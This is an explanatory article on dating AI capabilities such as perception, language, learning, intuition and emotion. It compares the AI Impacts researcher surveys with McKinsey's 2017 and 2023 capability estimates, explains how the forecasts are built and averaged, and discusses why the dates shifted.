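# Dating AI progress one capability at a time: perception, language, learning, intuition and emotion

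## What does it mean to put a date on a single AI capability?

AI forecasting tries to estimate when machines will be able to do things that only people can now do. Most of the well-known forecasts estimate when a machine will match human ability in all areas. The earliest such survey known to Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject in 2016 for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, dates from 1973, and almost everyone who answered it thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away. Other forecasters split intelligence into parts and date each one separately, such as recognising speech, understanding language and reading emotion. Separate dates are useful to, for example, a bank considering AI for its call centre, because the work doesn't require a machine that can do everything.

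A forecast such as "language understanding: 2030" leaves most of its content unstated, so two people can agree on it while expecting quite different things.

### Capabilities, tasks and occupations

The occupation of a bank's phone clerk consists of tasks, which are specific pieces of work with a describable result, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining where to find a form on the website. These tasks draw on capabilities, which are general abilities that many different tasks share. The clerk has to make out words over a bad line (speech recognition), work out what the caller wants (language understanding) and notice when the caller is getting angry (reading emotion). A machine that recognized speech perfectly but couldn't understand what callers wanted would not be able to do the clerk's job.

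Economists who study automation used to count occupations, then switched to tasks because a new technology rarely affects every part of a job equally. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* uses capabilities instead. A modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and most draw on several abilities at once, so a list of tasks is a poor way to describe what AI can do. The OECD chose nine capabilities, including language, social interaction and vision.

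But nobody can observe a capability directly. Anyone can check whether a machine ordered the right bank card, but they can only judge whether it understands language by how it performs such tasks. Forecasters who want a date that someone can later check therefore choose a task, set a standard of performance, and ask when machines will meet it. Such a task is a milestone. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), by the small research group AI Impacts, asked machine learning researchers about 32 tasks. One was a phone banking clerk's work, which the machine had to do "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans", including one-off requests.

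Katja Grace, who wrote up the results for AI Impacts, warned readers not to confuse such milestones with jobs. Machines should be able to do the narrow task of "math research" before they can do the whole job of "math researcher", because the job includes other tasks too. Jobs also depend on different capabilities. When the OECD (2026) later mapped its capabilities to occupations, it found some jobs most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision, so one capability's date can matter a great deal to a translator but hardly at all to a roofer.

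### The four choices behind a date

A date for an AI capability has a definite meaning only if the forecaster specifies the task, the threshold of performance that counts as arrival (such as that of the median human or an expert), and the cost or other resources the machine may use. The forecaster also has to say whether the date marks feasibility, when a system could do the task, or adoption, when it is actually used across workplaces.

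Muehlhauser was unusually explicit about most of this when he defined a machine that can do most human jobs. It should handle 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as a paid worker of median skill in each, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. He also suggested other thresholds for other purposes. Someone who cares about the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and human cost. Someone who worries about losing control of AI might pick a few jobs, such as computer security and negotiation, and require the skill of a 90th-percentile worker at any cost. He complained that forecasters almost never specify their target this closely, which leaves it unclear how to combine their answers.

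The date for "understands language" depends on which task is used to test it. In 2016 the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds that by 2021 a machine would beat an expert at answering factual questions that a quick web search can settle. The even-odds date was 2026 for giving good answers to factual questions with no definite correct answer, and 2036 for translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document as well as a team of human experts could.

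The date also depends on the threshold, even when the task stays the same. The survey's milestone for translating between popular languages required the machine only to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, and the median answer was seven years. AI Impacts did not ask about matching a professional translator. That date would presumably have been later, but we can't know by how much. Thresholds also vary within a single list. The machine has to equal a typical human at transcribing speech, but the best players at Go. The OECD concedes that its scales compare AI with average people in some places and with experts in others. If language seems to be ahead of vision on a chart like that, part of the gap may come from differences in the thresholds.

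It's easy to overlook cost when dating a capability. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if no lab chose to. This limits the effort of building the system but not the cost of running it, so a machine translator that cost more per page than a human one would still count. The same researchers used a stricter test for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. Adding a price condition to "understands language" may push the date back but can't bring it forward.

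A date for a capability can refer to when it becomes feasible or when it is adopted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to their 2023 survey, "Think feasibility, not adoption." Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, instead asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which falls somewhere between the two. A lab that could build a translator for a newly discovered language, but sees no reason to, meets the feasibility test but not this one. Wide use may take much longer. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite studies of American factories in which the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first adoption. They add that software spreads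 faster, noting that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

People who work on these questions still confuse what AI can do with whether it is deployed. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the question about automating every occupation told respondents to ignore adoption, but Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment. They say that language models drafted most of their RAND text, which may explain the mistake. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents misread the question in the same way.

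### Reading a forecast as a curve

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. For the phone banking milestone, AI Impacts asked some of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the task was feasible. The median answers were 3, 6 and 10 years, which from 2016 means 2019, 2022 and 2026. A smooth curve through these three points is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that machines have reached the milestone by each year. The curve never falls, and the year in which it crosses 50% is the median date, here 2022.

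The rest of the curve matters too. This one gives a 40% chance of arrival between 2019 and 2022 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2026. Someone who accepted this forecast and saw no competent phone banking machine in 2023 had no reason to think it had been refuted.

AI Impacts gave its other respondents fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities instead. They answered 40% within ten years, 75% within twenty and 99% within fifty. A straight line between the first two points crosses 50% in about 2029, so the wording alone moved the median date for the same task by roughly seven years.

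Combining many people's curves takes one more step. Grace and colleagues fitted a standard curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves year by year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, and so on up to Fₙ(t), the group's curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the group's median date is the year in which F(t) = 0.5. Suppose that one forecaster gives 90% by 2030 and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, so 2030 becomes the joint median date, even though one of them expects the milestone before then and the other after.

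Averaging the years people name gives yet another date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked for the year in which a machine able to do most human professions would be 50% likely to exist, and accepted any year up to 5000. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because very late answers raise the mean much more than the median.

### Three ways of producing a date

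The most common method is to ask experts. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Each of them dated four tasks out of 39, which gave about 250 estimates per task. These researchers know the technology first hand, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI does not make them expert forecasters. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. For HLMI, the median date was 17 years away when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when it fixed the years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus put similar questions to anyone who wants to answer and score the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say these platforms react quickly to news and are well calibrated on short-term questions, but a platform needs a milestone that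 someone can cleanly judge, which tends to narrow the capability being dated.

A forecaster can also fit a line to a regularly recorded quantity and extend it to find the year in which it crosses the threshold. Older versions of this method extended the growth of computing power until it matched the human brain. Muehlhauser gave these very little weight because estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude, though he also cited a 2012 review of past technology forecasts which suggested that extending quantitative trends is usually more accurate than expert judgement. Newer versions extend scores on standard tests, or the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Language and vision have decades of test results, but the OECD notes that social interaction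 and creativity lack formal assessments, so there is no trend to extend for them. Sarma and colleagues point out that even where tests exist, the leading ones often saturate within two years of release.

The remaining method is an analyst's structured judgement. The analyst lists what present systems cannot do, judges how hard each gap is to close, and converts the result into years. Muehlhauser gives the example of someone who reasons that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and several other things, that none of these is close, and that it must therefore be at least twenty years away. He had not seen anyone, himself included, use much more than gut feeling to convert the gaps into years. The judgement is more disciplined if the analyst first defines levels of capability. The OECD defined five for each capability, from solved problems at the bottom to full human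 equivalence at the top, and used expert opinion wherever it had no tests. This places current systems on a scale (as of November 2024, for the first ratings), but someone still has to estimate how long they will take to reach the higher levels. The consultancy McKinsey's dates for eighteen capabilities also rest on this kind of judgement. An analyst can use it to date any ability, including those nobody has measured, but the lack of measurement also makes the dates hard for outsiders to check.

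Agreement between expert surveys and extrapolations of computing power is weaker evidence than it looks. Muehlhauser thought it likely that well-known extrapolations had influenced experts' survey answers. If so, the two would agree even if both were wrong.

### What the names of the capabilities cover

Forecasters use "perception" to mean seeing and hearing, which involve recognizing objects, scenes and words from light or sound. Typical milestones are transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, or watching a short video of a house and producing a realistic view of it from another angle. Language starts after transcription, with understanding what the speaker means and working out a good reply.

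Learning nearly always means learning from few examples, because machines could already learn from many. In one of the AI Impacts milestones, the system sees a single labelled picture of a platypus and must then recognise platypuses in nature photographs. This task involves perception as much as learning, so a forecaster could list it under either heading.

Emotion covers three abilities that forecasters sometimes date separately: identifying a person's emotional state, drawing correct conclusions about it, and responding appropriately. None of the 32 tasks from 2016 is directly about any of these. The closest is a condition in the phone banking task that the machine should not annoy customers more than a human would.

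Intuition, in the sense of sound judgement without stated steps, is harder still to find. It isn't listed separately among the OECD's nine capabilities or the AI Impacts tasks, and the closest stand-ins are games. Strong Go players often can't say why a move is right. Angry Birds, in which the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult, rewards a feel for how objects will fall. Neither game tests intuition alone. By 2016 the program AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, so AI Impacts asked when a machine could do it after only as many practice games as a top human plays. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million, so a date for that milestone is largely a date for efficient learning. Explaining moves to a layman is a separate entry on the same list, so a system could pass every game on it and still be unable to give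 its reasons.

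## How did McKinsey date eighteen capabilities, and why did its dates move?

Few forecasters have put dates on emotional abilities. The consultancy McKinsey has dated three of them, alongside perception, language and reasoning, as part of estimating how much of the world's paid work machines could do and when. Its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, published the first dates in January 2017 and revised them in June 2023. The revision moved eight dates earlier, one by thirty years, and reversed the order in which McKinsey expected machines to gain language and emotional abilities.

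### From occupations to capabilities

McKinsey published an early version of the method in November 2015, in *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*. Its analysts split American jobs into about 2,000 work activities, listed the capabilities each activity needs, and compared existing technology with the human performance required. They concluded that machines could already do 45% of work activities, and could do another 13% if they came to understand language as well as the median person.

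The Institute's January 2017 report, *A future that works*, kept the 2,000 activities and put dates on the capabilities. In McKinsey slides of the same title, Kane (2017) shows how a job breaks down into activities, using the example of a shop assistant, who greets customers, answers questions about products, demonstrates them, processes sales and cleans the work area. Kane lists eighteen capabilities in five groups.

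| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Sensory perception | Sensory perception |
| Cognitive | Retrieving information; recognising known patterns; generating novel patterns; logical reasoning and problem solving; optimising and planning; creativity; articulating or displaying output; coordinating with multiple agents |
| Natural language | Generating language; understanding language |
| Social and emotional | Sensing; reasoning; output |
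| Physical | Fine motor skills; gross motor skills; navigation; mobility |

The list divides human ability unevenly. Emotion gets three entries, but seeing and hearing share one, so a machine that sees well but hears poorly has no clear place on it. Learning from few examples has no entry. The closest is recognising known patterns, which Kane equates with supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled). Intuition is missing too, unless part of it falls under creativity or problem solving.

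The analysts also judged how well a worker has to perform each capability in each activity, using the human median and the top quartile as their main thresholds. In the 2015 version they adjusted the required level for jobs in unpredictable settings, which makes sense because steering a trolley through a crowded shop takes better navigation than steering it through an empty warehouse. According to Kane, American workers spend 67% of their time on activities that need the most widely used capability at the median level or above, and 2% on activities that need the rarest. Recognising known patterns and generating language were the two most used.

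"Median" here describes a level of skill, not a median date. McKinsey's date for median performance in emotional reasoning is the year in which a machine reasons about people's emotions as well as a person of median ability does.

### How the Institute set its first dates

The Institute began by comparing existing technology with human performance. In 2017 it rated machines at the human median in sensory perception, and below it in language understanding and all three emotional capabilities.

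McKinsey's researchers dated future progress by surveying and interviewing experts and, where they had a metric, extending recent trends. The dates for emotional capabilities probably rest mostly on expert opinion, since there was hardly any trend to extend.

McKinsey gave each capability a range of years, from an earliest scenario to a latest one. These ranges are less informative than the AI Impacts curves because McKinsey didn't attach probabilities to its scenarios. If a capability arrived five years after the latest scenario, nobody could tell whether the experts had given that a 10% or a 1% chance.

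### The revision of June 2023

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* came out about seven months after ChatGPT. It covered roughly 850 occupations and 2,100 activities and included new expert assessments of the capabilities. The experts now expected machines to reach both the median and the top quartile of human performance earlier than they had thought in 2017. McKinsey attributed the earlier dates to generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content.

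In a later collection of charts, McKinsey compared its old and new dates for median performance in eleven of the eighteen capabilities. It left out the four physical capabilities, information retrieval, the recognition of known patterns, and planning.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | about 2055 | about 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | about 2048 | about 2023 | 25 |
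| Logical reasoning and problem solving | about 2043 | about 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | about 2050 | about 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | about 2048 | about 2031 | 17 |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | about 2045 | about 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | about 2037 | about 2030 | 7 |
| Generating novel patterns | about 2023 | about 2020 | 3 |
| Sensory perception | no change | no change | – |
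| Generating language | no change | no change | – |
| Articulating or displaying output | no change | no change | – |

The date for perception didn't change because the Institute had already put it at the human median in 2017. The same is presumably true of the other two unchanged dates. All the other dates became earlier.

The order of the capabilities changed as well as their dates. In 2017 McKinsey estimated that machines would read emotions around 2037 and understand language around 2055, the last date in the table. In 2023 it put language understanding around 2025 and emotional sensing around 2030. By the 2023 estimates, a company that had used the 2017 dates to decide which of its services to automate first would have put language and emotion in the wrong order.

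Within emotion, the order was still sensing, then output, then reasoning, but the gap between sensing an emotion and reasoning about it shrank from thirteen years to three.

The language date mattered most for McKinsey's wider results because so much work depends on language. McKinsey says that activities requiring language understanding take up 25% of total work time, and that some 40% of the activities people do at work need it at the human median or better. The first figure may count hours and the second activities, but McKinsey doesn't explain the difference.

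McKinsey's new dates and ratings raised its estimate of the share of work hours that existing technology could in theory automate from about 50% to between 60% and 70%. The automation potential of managing people and developing talent rose from 16% to 49%, while that of physical work changed much less. McKinsey estimated that generative AI added 39 percentage points to the automation potential for educators and workforce trainers, and 4 for builders.

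### Why the chart and the report disagree about language

The text and the chart in the June 2023 report give different dates for language understanding. In the text, McKinsey says its earlier work had put the earliest year machines might reach the human median at 2027, and its new analysis puts it at 2023. The chart gives 2055 and 2025.

The two pairs of dates are probably opposite ends of the same ranges. The chart shows each estimate as a bar covering a span of years, and McKinsey's description of it refers to the "latest median estimates". This could mean either the newest estimates of when machines reach the median or the late end of each bar. The second reading would make the numbers consistent, with the range for language understanding running from 2027 to 2055 in the 2017 estimates and from 2023 to 2025 in the 2023 estimates. It would also fit a remark in the June report that the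 gap between the early and late scenarios had narrowed since 2017. McKinsey doesn't say which meaning it intended.

If the inference is right, the table exaggerates how far opinion moved. The early end of the range for language moved by only four years. The large change was at the late end, where the experts no longer thought a delay into the 2050s was possible. The dates for emotional capabilities would also be the late ends of their ranges, so McKinsey's experts would have thought machines could match the median person at reading emotions before 2030.

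McKinsey says in its caption that human-level performance is in some cases coming 40 years sooner than experts had thought, but no date in the table moved by more than 30 years. The larger figure may refer to top-quartile performance, which McKinsey expects machines to reach in all of these capabilities before 2040. For emotional reasoning, that would leave less than seven years between machines matching the median person and matching the top quarter of people.

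McKinsey reads the narrower ranges as a sign of greater confidence. Some narrowing is natural, because it's easier to date something that has nearly happened, and by mid-2023 the experts could try GPT-4. But the range for language seems to have shrunk from 28 years to two, which leaves almost no room for error. The experts had also just been badly surprised, which seems like a reason to widen the ranges for capabilities that machines hadn't yet reached, such as emotional reasoning.

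### The slowest capability sets the date

McKinsey's real interest was in activities, and most activities need several capabilities at once. Its rule is that a machine can do an activity only when technology has reached the required level in every capability the activity needs. Suppose an activity needs k capabilities, and machines reach the required level of them in the years t₁, t₂, … tₖ. The activity then becomes technically feasible in the year

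T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

A shop assistant dealing with an angry customer has to understand the complaint, notice how upset the customer is, and work out what would calm things down. If each of these takes median human skill, the 2023 estimates give dates of 2025 for understanding language, 2030 for emotional sensing and 2033 for emotional reasoning. A machine would need all three capabilities to handle the customer, so the date to use is the latest one, 2033. The average of the three dates is about 2029, when the machine would still lack both emotional capabilities.

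Under this rule, changing a capability's date can move an activity's date by many years or not at all. With the 2017 dates, the same complaint would have been out of reach until 2055, because language understanding came last. Revising only language, from 2055 to 2025, would have made the activity possible just five years earlier, in 2050, when emotional reasoning was due. Revising only the emotional capabilities would not have changed the activity's date. The experts revised both, which moved the activity 22 years earlier and made emotional reasoning, rather than language understanding, the last capability to arrive.

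The 13% in the 2015 article follows the same logic. It covers only the activities for which language understanding was the one missing capability. Activities that also needed, say, better emotional reasoning could not have been automated even if machines had understood language perfectly.

In the January 2017 report, language understanding was the largest constraint, delaying 18% of activities in the earliest scenario and 40% in the latest. The increase makes sense if language was the last capability to arrive in the latest scenario, because it would then delay every activity that needed it. The 40% also matches the share of activities that McKinsey said in 2023 need median language understanding, though this may be a coincidence.

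McKinsey uses the early date for every capability in its earliest scenario and the late date for every capability in its latest. In practice, some capabilities will probably come early and others late. Because a single late capability is enough to hold up an activity, the dates for activities that need many capabilities will tend to fall later than the midpoint between the two scenarios.

The rule also treats separate capabilities as if they could be readily combined. Having one system that understands complaints and another that recognises anger in a voice does not guarantee a system that can do both during one phone call. McKinsey deals with this in a separate step.

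### From capability to working product and wide use

This step is solution development, the time needed to turn the necessary capabilities into a product that does a particular activity. The 2017 report put it at one year on average in the earliest scenario and nine in the latest. For the angry customer, one year of development moves the date from 2033 to 2034, and nine years moves it to 2042. If the dates in the chart are late-end dates, 2042 is the consistent choice because it pairs a late capability date with a late development time.

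The eight-year difference between the scenarios is larger than the spread of the 2023 estimates for the three emotional capabilities, which run from 2030 to 2033. Anyone planning around these dates would gain more from finding out how long a complaints system takes to build and test than from learning whether emotional reasoning is due in 2032 or 2034.

Even after a system has been developed, a business has little reason to buy it if it costs more than the people it would replace, so McKinsey compares the price of the technology with wages in each occupation and country. Its model has automation arriving later in China, India and Mexico than in countries where wages are higher. The last delay is the time the technology takes to spread through the economy, which McKinsey bases on how long earlier technologies took.

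Because of these later steps, the adoption dates moved much less than the capability dates. In the 2017 scenarios, half of the time spent on existing work activities would be automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The 2023 scenarios put this between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey describes the shift as roughly a decade, although the midpoints are eight years apart. That is about a quarter of the thirty-year shift in the chart's date for language understanding. The adoption estimate moved less because automating many activities still had to wait for other capabilities, and because faster laboratory progress does little to shorten procurement or lower the price of a robot.

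McKinsey acknowledges the uncertainty at this stage, saying that its scenarios cover a wide range of outcomes and that the pace will depend on decisions about investment, deployment and regulation. It also warns that a capability demonstrated in a lab may not be ready for immediate use in a product. In 2017, Kane had similarly told his audience that adoption would take decades and that its timing was very uncertain.

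### How much the dates are worth

The breakdown into activities and capabilities is useful even to someone who doubts the dates. Forecasters who use it have to specify what a job consists of, and the slowest-capability rule keeps them from making the common mistake of assuming that a machine good at most of a task can nearly do it. Someone who disagrees with McKinsey about emotional reasoning can enter a different year for that capability and see which activities' dates change.

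The dates are much weaker evidence, mainly because no named test settles any of them. McKinsey says it compared technology with people on the "business-related tasks required from human workers", which rules out chess and poetry but doesn't make clear whose median counts. The median nurse is probably better at noticing distress than the median adult, so a machine could match the median adult but not the median nurse. Two experts could agree on everything a system can and can't do and still disagree about whether it has reached the human median in emotional output. AI Impacts avoided much of this problem by asking about tasks with a described result.

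The entry for generating novel patterns shows how loose the standard is. In 2017 McKinsey dated it to about 2023. In 2023 it revised the date to about 2020, which means the experts had decided that machines had already reached the human median. Because McKinsey named no test that a system had to pass, this judgement about the past is as hard to check as the old forecast.

The experts' reasoning is also largely unpublished, which makes the 2023 revision hard to interpret. All eight dates may have moved together for a good reason, since a single language model can answer questions, write stories, solve problems and comment on how a person seems to feel, so one advance could bring several capabilities closer at once. Another possibility is that ChatGPT impressed the experts and made them more optimistic about everything. The differing sizes of the shifts count somewhat against this, because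 general enthusiasm is unlikely to have moved emotional sensing by seven years and language understanding by thirty. Outsiders would need to see the individual estimates and the arguments behind them to tell how much each explanation accounts for the change.

The McKinsey Global Institute says that the firm's partners fund all of its work and that no business or government commissions any of it. This protects it from the influence of outside clients, but McKinsey still has an interest of its own. The 2023 report ends with the words "The time to act is now," and the firm sells advice to companies that are worried about falling behind.

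McKinsey sells advice, which is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on its dates, but isn't good evidence that they are too early. It was also selling advice in 2017, when it published a date of about 2055 for language understanding, and its adoption scenarios have always been slower than would help it sell advice. The missing tests and arguments are the bigger problem, and would be just as serious if a university had published the chart.

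### What became of the dates in 2025

McKinsey's next large study of automation, *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that existing technology could in theory do the activities that fill 57% of American work hours. Software "agents" account for 44 percentage points of this and robots for the other 13. The estimate includes systems that researchers have demonstrated only in a lab, and Yee and colleagues stress that it isn't a forecast of job losses. They present it without a timetable of separate capabilities like the one in the 2023 chart.

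McKinsey's Skill Change Index estimates how much automation over the next five years could affect the skills that employers ask for. Accounting and coding are among the most exposed, and negotiation and coaching among the least. Each of these skills draws on several of McKinsey's original eighteen capabilities, so the index can't be converted into a date for language or emotion.

About two-thirds of American work hours involve no physical work, and roughly a third of those hours draw on social and emotional skills that Yee and colleagues consider still mostly beyond AI's abilities. Their examples include a teacher reading a student's expression and a salesperson sensing that a client is losing interest. They say agents would have to interpret intention and emotion to go further, but they don't estimate when that will happen. Their assessment is consistent with the 2023 estimate of 2030 to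 2033 but doesn't confirm it.

The 57% isn't comparable with the 60% to 70% from 2023, so the lower figure doesn't mean that machines had become less capable. The 2023 estimate was for the world economy, and the 2025 one is for the United States. The 57% is also the late scenario of the expert estimates, and the early scenario gives 65%. Both scenarios are for 2024, a year that was already over, so the experts' estimates of what existing machines could do differed by 8% of all American work hours.

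## What dates have AI researchers given for separate tasks?

McKinsey's experts gave dates for broad abilities without naming tests for them. Other forecasters have asked AI researchers when machines will do specific tasks, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room or folding laundry. The researchers who answered in 2016 expected machines to transcribe speech and translate passably by about 2024, to master Go by 2034 with only as many practice games as a human plays, and to write a bestselling novel by 2049. By 2023, researchers expected even the novel within ten years. Nobody asked the researchers to date an emotional task.

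### Who gave the dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes AI Impacts' first survey, from 2016. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Each respondent saw a random selection from the list of 32 tasks, so only 24 to 52 people gave dates for each task.

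Two members of that team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran a similar survey with other colleagues in 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. About 20% replied, but many skipped the forecasting questions, so 296 people gave usable answers. Each gave dates for three tasks, an average of 36.5 forecasts per task.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, inviting half of the researchers who had published at the two conferences the year before. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added four more venues and offered each participant $50. Their invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients replied, about four times as many people as in 2022. With around 250 answers per task, the 2023 dates depend much less on who happened to reply than the earlier dates do.

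Low response rates would matter most if the people who replied had unusual views about AI. The 2016 respondents had fewer citations on average than the researchers who didn't reply (about 2,700 compared with 4,500), and Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in 2019. This difference probably didn't distort the dates much, because citation counts did not predict when the 2016 respondents expected human-level AI. Neither team could check whether the researchers who didn't reply had different views.

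A bigger concern is that respondents were often predicting dates for tasks outside their own field. All three AI Impacts surveys assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in speech recognition might have been asked when a robot would fold laundry. The 2016 team acknowledged that NIPS and ICML represent machine learning better than AI as a whole, and suggested that future surveys include roboticists and cognitive scientists. The venues added in 2023 cover more of AI, but none specialises in robots or human emotion.

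The teams also worded their questions differently. AI Impacts always asked when a task would be feasible, while Zhang and colleagues asked when it would be publicly achieved. Both teams asked half of their respondents to name years and the other half to give probabilities for fixed numbers of years. Those numbers were 10, 20 and 50 in the 2016 survey and 1, 5 and 10 in the 2019 survey.

### The dates for sixteen tasks

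The table sorts sixteen tasks by the capability they mainly draw on. The columns marked "all" combine both halves of the sample. The two middle columns include only people who named years, so 2016 and 2019 can be compared on the same question format. A dash in these columns marks a task that Zhang and colleagues left out.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues give exact waiting times only for the slowest tasks. They plot the others on a chart, along with the 2022 dates, so most entries in the last column are limits. "By 2033" means that AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI could do the task within ten years.

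| Task | 2016, all | 2016, named years | 2019, named years | 2023, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | | | | |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2026 | 2024 | by 2033 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic view from another angle | 2028 | – | – | by 2033 |
| **Learning** | | | | |
| Recognise an object after seeing one labelled picture | 2025 | 2024 | 2029 | by 2033 |
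| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes' practice | 2028 | – | – | by 2033 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 | 2026 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of practice games | 2034 | – | – | by 2033 |
| **Language** | | | | |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | 2024 | by 2033 |
| Do a phone banking clerk's work | 2024 | 2022 | 2027 | by 2033 |
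| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | 2025 | 2026 | 2022 | by 2033 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 2029 | by 2033 |
| Decode an unknown language from one bilingual document | 2033 | – | – | by 2033 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | 2046 | 2034 | by 2033 |
| **Physical skill** | | | | |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2022 | 2029 | by 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | by 2033 |
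| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | – | – | by 2033 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | not asked | – | – | 2040 |

Some of the 2016 dates differ from the medians that AI Impacts first published, such as 2022 for phone banking, because those medians included only answers from people who named years.

The dates vary more within some capabilities than between them. In 2016, AI researchers' earliest dates for perception, learning and language all fell in 2024 or 2025, but their dates for language tasks ranged from 2024 to 2049. A forecaster could have defended almost any single date for language in that range by choosing a suitable task. Around the same time, McKinsey's experts put language understanding between about 2027 and 2055, if the two dates McKinsey published are the ends of one range. The AI researchers thought a machine would probably be able to handle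 a bank's callers, including their one-off requests, before about 2027.

The 2016 respondents also expected learning from little data to take much longer to achieve than learning from a lot. They gave machines six years to beat the best human players at StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game with hidden information, if practice was unlimited. They gave 17.6 years for Go if the machine could play only as many practice games as a human. But limited practice didn't always mean a late date. They expected a machine to beat novices at half of a set of old Atari games, after twenty minutes' practice, in only 6.6 years. They expected matching a novice at any randomly chosen game, after less than ten minutes' practice, to take almost twice as long. The Atari task allows more practice and lets the machine fail at half of the games, so the later date for the other task may reflect the variety of games as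 much as the speed of learning.

Laundry has the earliest 2016 date in the table, so these researchers did not expect physical work as a whole to come last. In 2023 the wiring task, which AI Impacts had just added, got a much later date than any other physical task in the table. The machine has to wire a new house from a one-sentence instruction, with no further help, which takes planning as well as dexterity.

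### Why the bestselling novel moved by 25 years

The predicted date for the novel changed more than any other in the table. Zhang and colleagues report that it moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. The 2016 team had originally published 2049, but Zhang and colleagues got 2059 by reanalysing the same answers with a different method of averaging. They also used that method for their own data, so 2059 and 2034 can be compared fairly.

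The task became harder, so changes to it can't explain the move. In 2016 the machine had to write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. In 2019 only a novel counted, and it had to reach the list, which requires a publisher and many buyers as well as good writing.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had been impressed by language models built on the transformer, a neural network design that had greatly improved how machines handle text. This is plausible, and it fits some other dates. For example, among people who named years, the median wait for a machine that could read aloud like a voice actor fell from ten years to three. But the date for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier, an even bigger change than the novel's, and better handling of text doesn't obviously explain that. The novel,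 the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems had the three latest dates in 2016, and all three moved earlier by more than a decade. Distant dates like these can move further, and people have less evidence to base them on.

The samples were also small. In 2016, 27 people gave a date for the novel, and in 2019, 35 did. The difference between the two groups' answers was not statistically significant. One 2019 respondent thought a 50% chance was a thousand years away, which helped to push the mean wait up from 37 years to 73.

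The shift appears in both halves of the sample, which makes it more believable. Among people who named years, the median time until a 50% chance of success fell from 30 years to 15. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within ten years rose from 1% to 20%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey collected about seven times as many answers per task as in 2019, and its respondents also gave the novel at least even odds by 2033. They were answering the original, easier question, for which the 2016 date was 2049, so the date moved at least sixteen years earlier.

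### Did researchers become more optimistic between 2016 and 2019?

Zhang and colleagues asked again about eighteen of the 2016 tasks and found that thirteen of the combined dates had moved earlier. They argue that the new wording can't explain the earlier dates, since a task can't be achieved before it is feasible, so opinions must have changed. A later date could mean either that respondents had become more pessimistic or that they had allowed time for a lab to decide to do the work and publish it. The date for laundry moved from 2022 to 2029 among respondents who named years, and the new wording may explain some of that delay.

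The evidence for growing optimism is weaker than the count of thirteen suggests, because the two halves of the sample disagree. Among people who named years, the median date moved later for ten of the eighteen tasks and earlier for seven. People who gave probabilities became much more optimistic about many of the same tasks. The median wait for recognising an object from a single picture, for example, rose from eight years to ten among those who named years, while the median chance of success within ten years rose from 25% to 60% among those who gave probabilities.

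Some of that increase is natural, because ten years from 2019 ends three years later than ten years from 2016. The rest may have come from the changed list of years. Respondents were asked about ten, twenty and fifty years in 2016, and about one, five and ten in 2019. People may give ten years a high probability when it is the longest period on the list, but save their high probabilities for fifty years when that is included.

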